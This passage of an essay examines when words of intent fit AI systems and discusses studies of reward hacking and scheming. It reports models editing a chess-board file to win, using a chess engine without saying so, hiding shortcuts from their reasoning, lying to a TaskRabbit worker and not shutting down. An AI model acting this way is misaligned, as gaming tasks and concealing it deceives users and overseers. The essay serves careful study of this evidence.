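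One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, an early program whose name had caused needless excitement. He thought it should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which describes what it did.

Some of Playfun's parts have names that suggest human thinking. A "future" is a list of button presses, and the "optimistic score" is a sum that leaves out losses. If we call the lists G1 and the sum G2, Murphy's suggestion that the program knows all the futures are bad in Bubble Bobble becomes the statement that G2 is low for every available step. This is still informative, but it no longer sounds like it describes someone in trouble.

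"Reward" is another such name. In reinforcement learning a reward is a number, but in ordinary use it is something that a person or an animal is glad to get. Saying that the boat's agent received rewards for hitting targets can therefore suggest that it enjoyed them, even if journalists add nothing to the description.

McDermott's renaming can remove too much, though. If we renamed every part of a strong chess program, its "threat" to the queen would become a series of numbers, but a player who ignored the threat would still lose the queen. Renaming helps us find out how a program works without being swayed by its vocabulary. We can then put back the words that help us predict what the program will do, following Dennett's proposal.

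### The three phrases in a changed game

Changing the game is a good way to find out what a phrase predicts. Someone who says that the boat "wanted points" should expect it to go wherever the points are. If a designer moved the targets from the lagoon to a side channel and trained a new agent, that prediction would probably be right, and making it requires no knowledge of the learning algorithm. So the phrase has some value for predicting what training will produce.

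Words of intent are less reliable for an agent that has finished training, because it may repeat an old routine that no longer earns points. If the targets stayed in place but stopped giving points, a person playing for points would soon leave the lagoon, while the boat's agent might keep circling.

The researchers who tested the CoinRun agent with a misplaced coin also ran an experiment that shows how attributing a goal to a program can lead to bad predictions. They trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. It earned reward for each chest it opened, which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. We would have predicted this behavior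 much better by assuming that the agent wanted keys than by assuming that it wanted reward. Without a similar test of the boat, we can't tell whether its trained agent was pursuing points, those three targets, or that particular circle.

"Chose to burn" is harder to justify. If it means only that the boat will keep circling and catching fire, it adds nothing to what we knew from the video, like the statement about the lectern. It would be informative only if it helped us predict what the boat would do elsewhere. Someone who took the phrase seriously might expect the boat to seek out fire on another course, or to prefer a burning loop to one without fire that scored just as well. Nobody has reported anything like this, and if the fire was a side effect rather than a means, both predictions would be wrong.

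Saying that playfun "knew it would lose" predicts its behavior well over short periods and badly over longer ones. Suppose a version of Tetris warned that the game would end in 20 seconds unless the player pressed B within the next second. Anyone who could read the warning would press B. Playfun looked at most about 13 seconds ahead, so none of its simulations would reach the end of the game, and it would press B only if that happened to raise one of its values sooner. If the warning gave 10 seconds instead, some of its longer simulations would include the ending, and playfun might well press B.

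An observer who credited playfun with knowledge would be surprised by the first result. In such cases, Dennett advises dropping to the design stance, where the limit on the simulations explains the failure. "It could foresee the next 13 seconds" is accurate for both versions of the game. "Knew it would lose" also implies that playfun represented the end as a defeat, which is one of the steps in the popular story that its scoring method had no way to represent.

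### Why people see intention in a harmful side effect

An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggests why people find "chose to burn" natural even though it predicts so little. For "Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language" (2003), he asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment.

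Of the people who read this version, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 percent said he helped the environment intentionally. The chairman's knowledge, indifference and interest in profit were the same in both versions.

Knobe found a similar gap with a second story, in which a lieutenant sends soldiers to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. 77 percent of participants called the effect intentional when the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, compared with 30 percent when it moved them out of it. Knobe concluded that people's judgment of whether a side effect is good or bad influences whether they call it intentional.

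This could help explain the boat story. Its agent pursued points, and something that looks bad happened along the way. If people apply the same habit to machines, they would be more inclined to see intent in the boat's burning than in a pleasant side effect. Knobe's results alone can't confirm this hypothesis. In his stories, someone warns the chairman about the harm and he says he doesn't care, but the boat's agent received no warning. The philosopher Richard Holton argued in "Norms and the Knobe Effect" (2010) that people respond to the knowing violation of a norm. If he is right, the effect should weaken once readers learn that the agent may not have registered the fire.

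Some evidence shows that people do extend such judgments to machines. In "Guilty Artificial Minds" (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 participants a story in which a person, a group or a robot run by AI knowingly risks causing serious harm. Participants attributed mental states such as recklessness to all three to a similar degree, and they did not switch to a metaphorical sense of the words when given the chance. But Stuart and Kneer compared harmful outcomes with neutral ones rather than helpful ones, so they did not repeat Knobe's test.

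A direct test would be easy to run. Experimenters could tell half of their participants that the boat kept catching fire as it circled for points, and the other half that its spray kept putting out fires on other boats, then ask both groups whether the boat did this on purpose. A large gap between their answers would suggest that people say the boat "chose to burn" partly because the fire is bad. If there was no gap, the phrase may have caught on simply because a burning boat is memorable.

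### Programs that leave more evidence

The boat's agent produced steering movements, and playfun produced button presses. It is easier to find out whether words of intent are justified for a language model, because the model also produces text and experimenters can change its task by rewriting a sentence.

Willison (2025) reproduced part of the record of a Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's model o1-preview played against a powerful chess engine. The model wrote that a direct approach might not be enough, and that it would replace the position stored in a file with one in which Black had a decisive advantage, so that the engine would resign. Its next command altered that file. "It planned to change the position" is fair shorthand because the model wrote down the plan before acting on it. Neither the boat nor playfun left a comparable record of a plan.

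*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025), the study that grew out of these tests, reported that o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without any suggestion that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work. Whether to call this cheating depends on what the model had reason to think the task allowed, since a programmer testing a chess engine may edit the same file for good reasons.

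Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested that point on a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model's instructions were that it was being evaluated on its chess ability and that only a win would score. A strong chess engine was available on the same computer. The model used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

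Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition, which required the judgments under test to come from the model's own thinking. The definition did not mention engines or forbid any tool. The model read it at the start of all five games, never used the engine, and lost every game.

Five games without the engine are enough to rule out the old behaviour, but not occasional use. If the model had still used the engine in nine games out of ten, the chance of five games without it would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If it used the engine in one game out of five, that chance would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

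Hoang looked for a shorter wording by trying 41 versions of the instructions three times each, then testing the five most promising in ten new games each. The new games matter because the best of 41 versions may have done well early by luck. The model used the engine in one game of ten when the instructions referred to "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability". A linked definition that read only "Your own knowledge" was less effective, and the model used the engine in three games of ten.

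These results count against the claim that the model wanted to win by any means. A player with that aim would have used the engine under every wording, since a loss scored nothing. The results also count against a fixed habit of using whatever tools are available. The model's behaviour depended on what the instructions asked for, so it makes sense to say that it was trying to do the task as it interpreted it. The evidence supports this claim about intent, which differs from the one the 20 games alone would have suggested.

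Hoang distinguished failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one, and concluded that the experiment weakened the case that the model had knowingly broken a rule. Some of that case remains, because most people would understand a test of chess ability to exclude an engine, as Hoang accepted, and the model's silence about the engine might have been concealment. But a model that saw nothing wrong with the engine would also have had no special reason to mention it. Asking the model after each game how it had chosen its moves would help to separate these explanations.

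In a comment under the post, Brendan Long objected that a user needs to know in advance that a model will do what the user intends, and can't try every phrasing to see which works. This is a good objection to relying on the model, but it doesn't show that the model intended to cheat, since a system that misreads instructions can be as dangerous as one that deliberately disobeys them.

Written plans are also less reliable evidence than the o1-preview example suggests. Google analysed an existing small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became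 26 percent more frequent.

The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who counted only the incriminating words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

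In a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google took this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the decrease. Training had made certain words less likely, much as it made the boat's circling more likely, so reasoning that doesn't mention hacking is weak evidence that a model isn't hacking. The figures don't show that the model learned to hide its intentions.

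### The dispute over mental vocabulary

Researchers disagree about how freely to use words of intent for today's models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research into "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

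The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded all interactions between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange. The simpler explanation, that Nim had learned to sign a lot to get food and tickles, fitted the records better than language did.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the evidence about AI. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. As with the boat and the Tetris pause, the event was real, but people usually credit the program with more than the record supports.

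Summerfield and colleagues also objected to how Bondarenko and colleagues counted hacks at chess. The count included unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the engine, but may simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues did accept the main claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games.

Summerfield and colleagues proposed a test that resembles McDermott's renaming, applied to a whole experiment. In some studies, researchers instruct a model both to finish its work and to shut down, and it sometimes fails to shut down. The proposed test keeps the conflict but uses a harmless story, in which the model must recommend one dessert after learning that another is better. If the model wavers just as often over desserts, the shutdown result is evidence about how the model handles contradictory instructions, and readers infer a fear of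 death because of the shutdown story.

They accepted that mental terms can form part of a reasonable description, but asked for evidence suited to each term. Deception, for example, requires that a model give false information while holding an accurate representation of the facts, so an error alone doesn't justify the word.

People can use mental vocabulary to warn about AI without believing in a scheming machine. Clark's warning doesn't depend on whether AI systems are self-aware. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models as pursuing "apparent task success" and attributes most of their behaviour to a jumble of motivations that did well in training. The post expresses doubt that this amounts to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage, but warns that the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. Words such as "motivation" are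 useful here because they lead a reader to expect models to give polished reports of unfinished work on tasks nobody has tested yet.

A stronger argument for using words of intent freely is that scheming could do enormous harm, so even anecdotes should count as evidence of it while there is time to act. Summerfield and colleagues replied that the importance of an outcome should not change how we assess the evidence. They compared an isolated incident to a tennis player calling a good serve out, which doesn't show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. Their reply seems right, and accepting it doesn't rule out precautions. People insure houses against fires they don't expect, and a government can likewise guard against scheming because it might happen, without anyone claiming that it already has.

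It is more productive to debate which predictions the words support. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes trained reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward. Flexible pursuit of a goal adapts when circumstances change, whereas a reflex persists even when it no longer helps reach the goal. The post classes the problems in Redwood Research's list as reflexes.

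Playfun may have been more flexible than the boat's agent, because it ran new simulations before every step and would have adjusted at once if a different button had started to raise its values. So although playfun was the older and simpler program, the claim that it was pursuing its measure of progress is well supported. The same claim about the boat's agent is safe only as a description of what training favoured.

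However, behavioural tests cannot always reveal a model's goal. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of the safety laboratory Apollo Research doubted that recent incidents came from models with coherent long-term schemes. He thought that current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval, but pointed out that a model with a real long-term goal could behave the same way during a test.

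Falling rates of cheating don't remove this difficulty. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The quotation in the headline extends a finding about small tasks to larger ones, and words of intent are supposed to support this kind of prediction. The prediction would hold if the same goal led to cheating in both settings, but might fail if the cheating was a reflex tied to one type of task. To find out, researchers would have to vary the stakes while keeping the task the same, and measure both what the models did and what they wrote.
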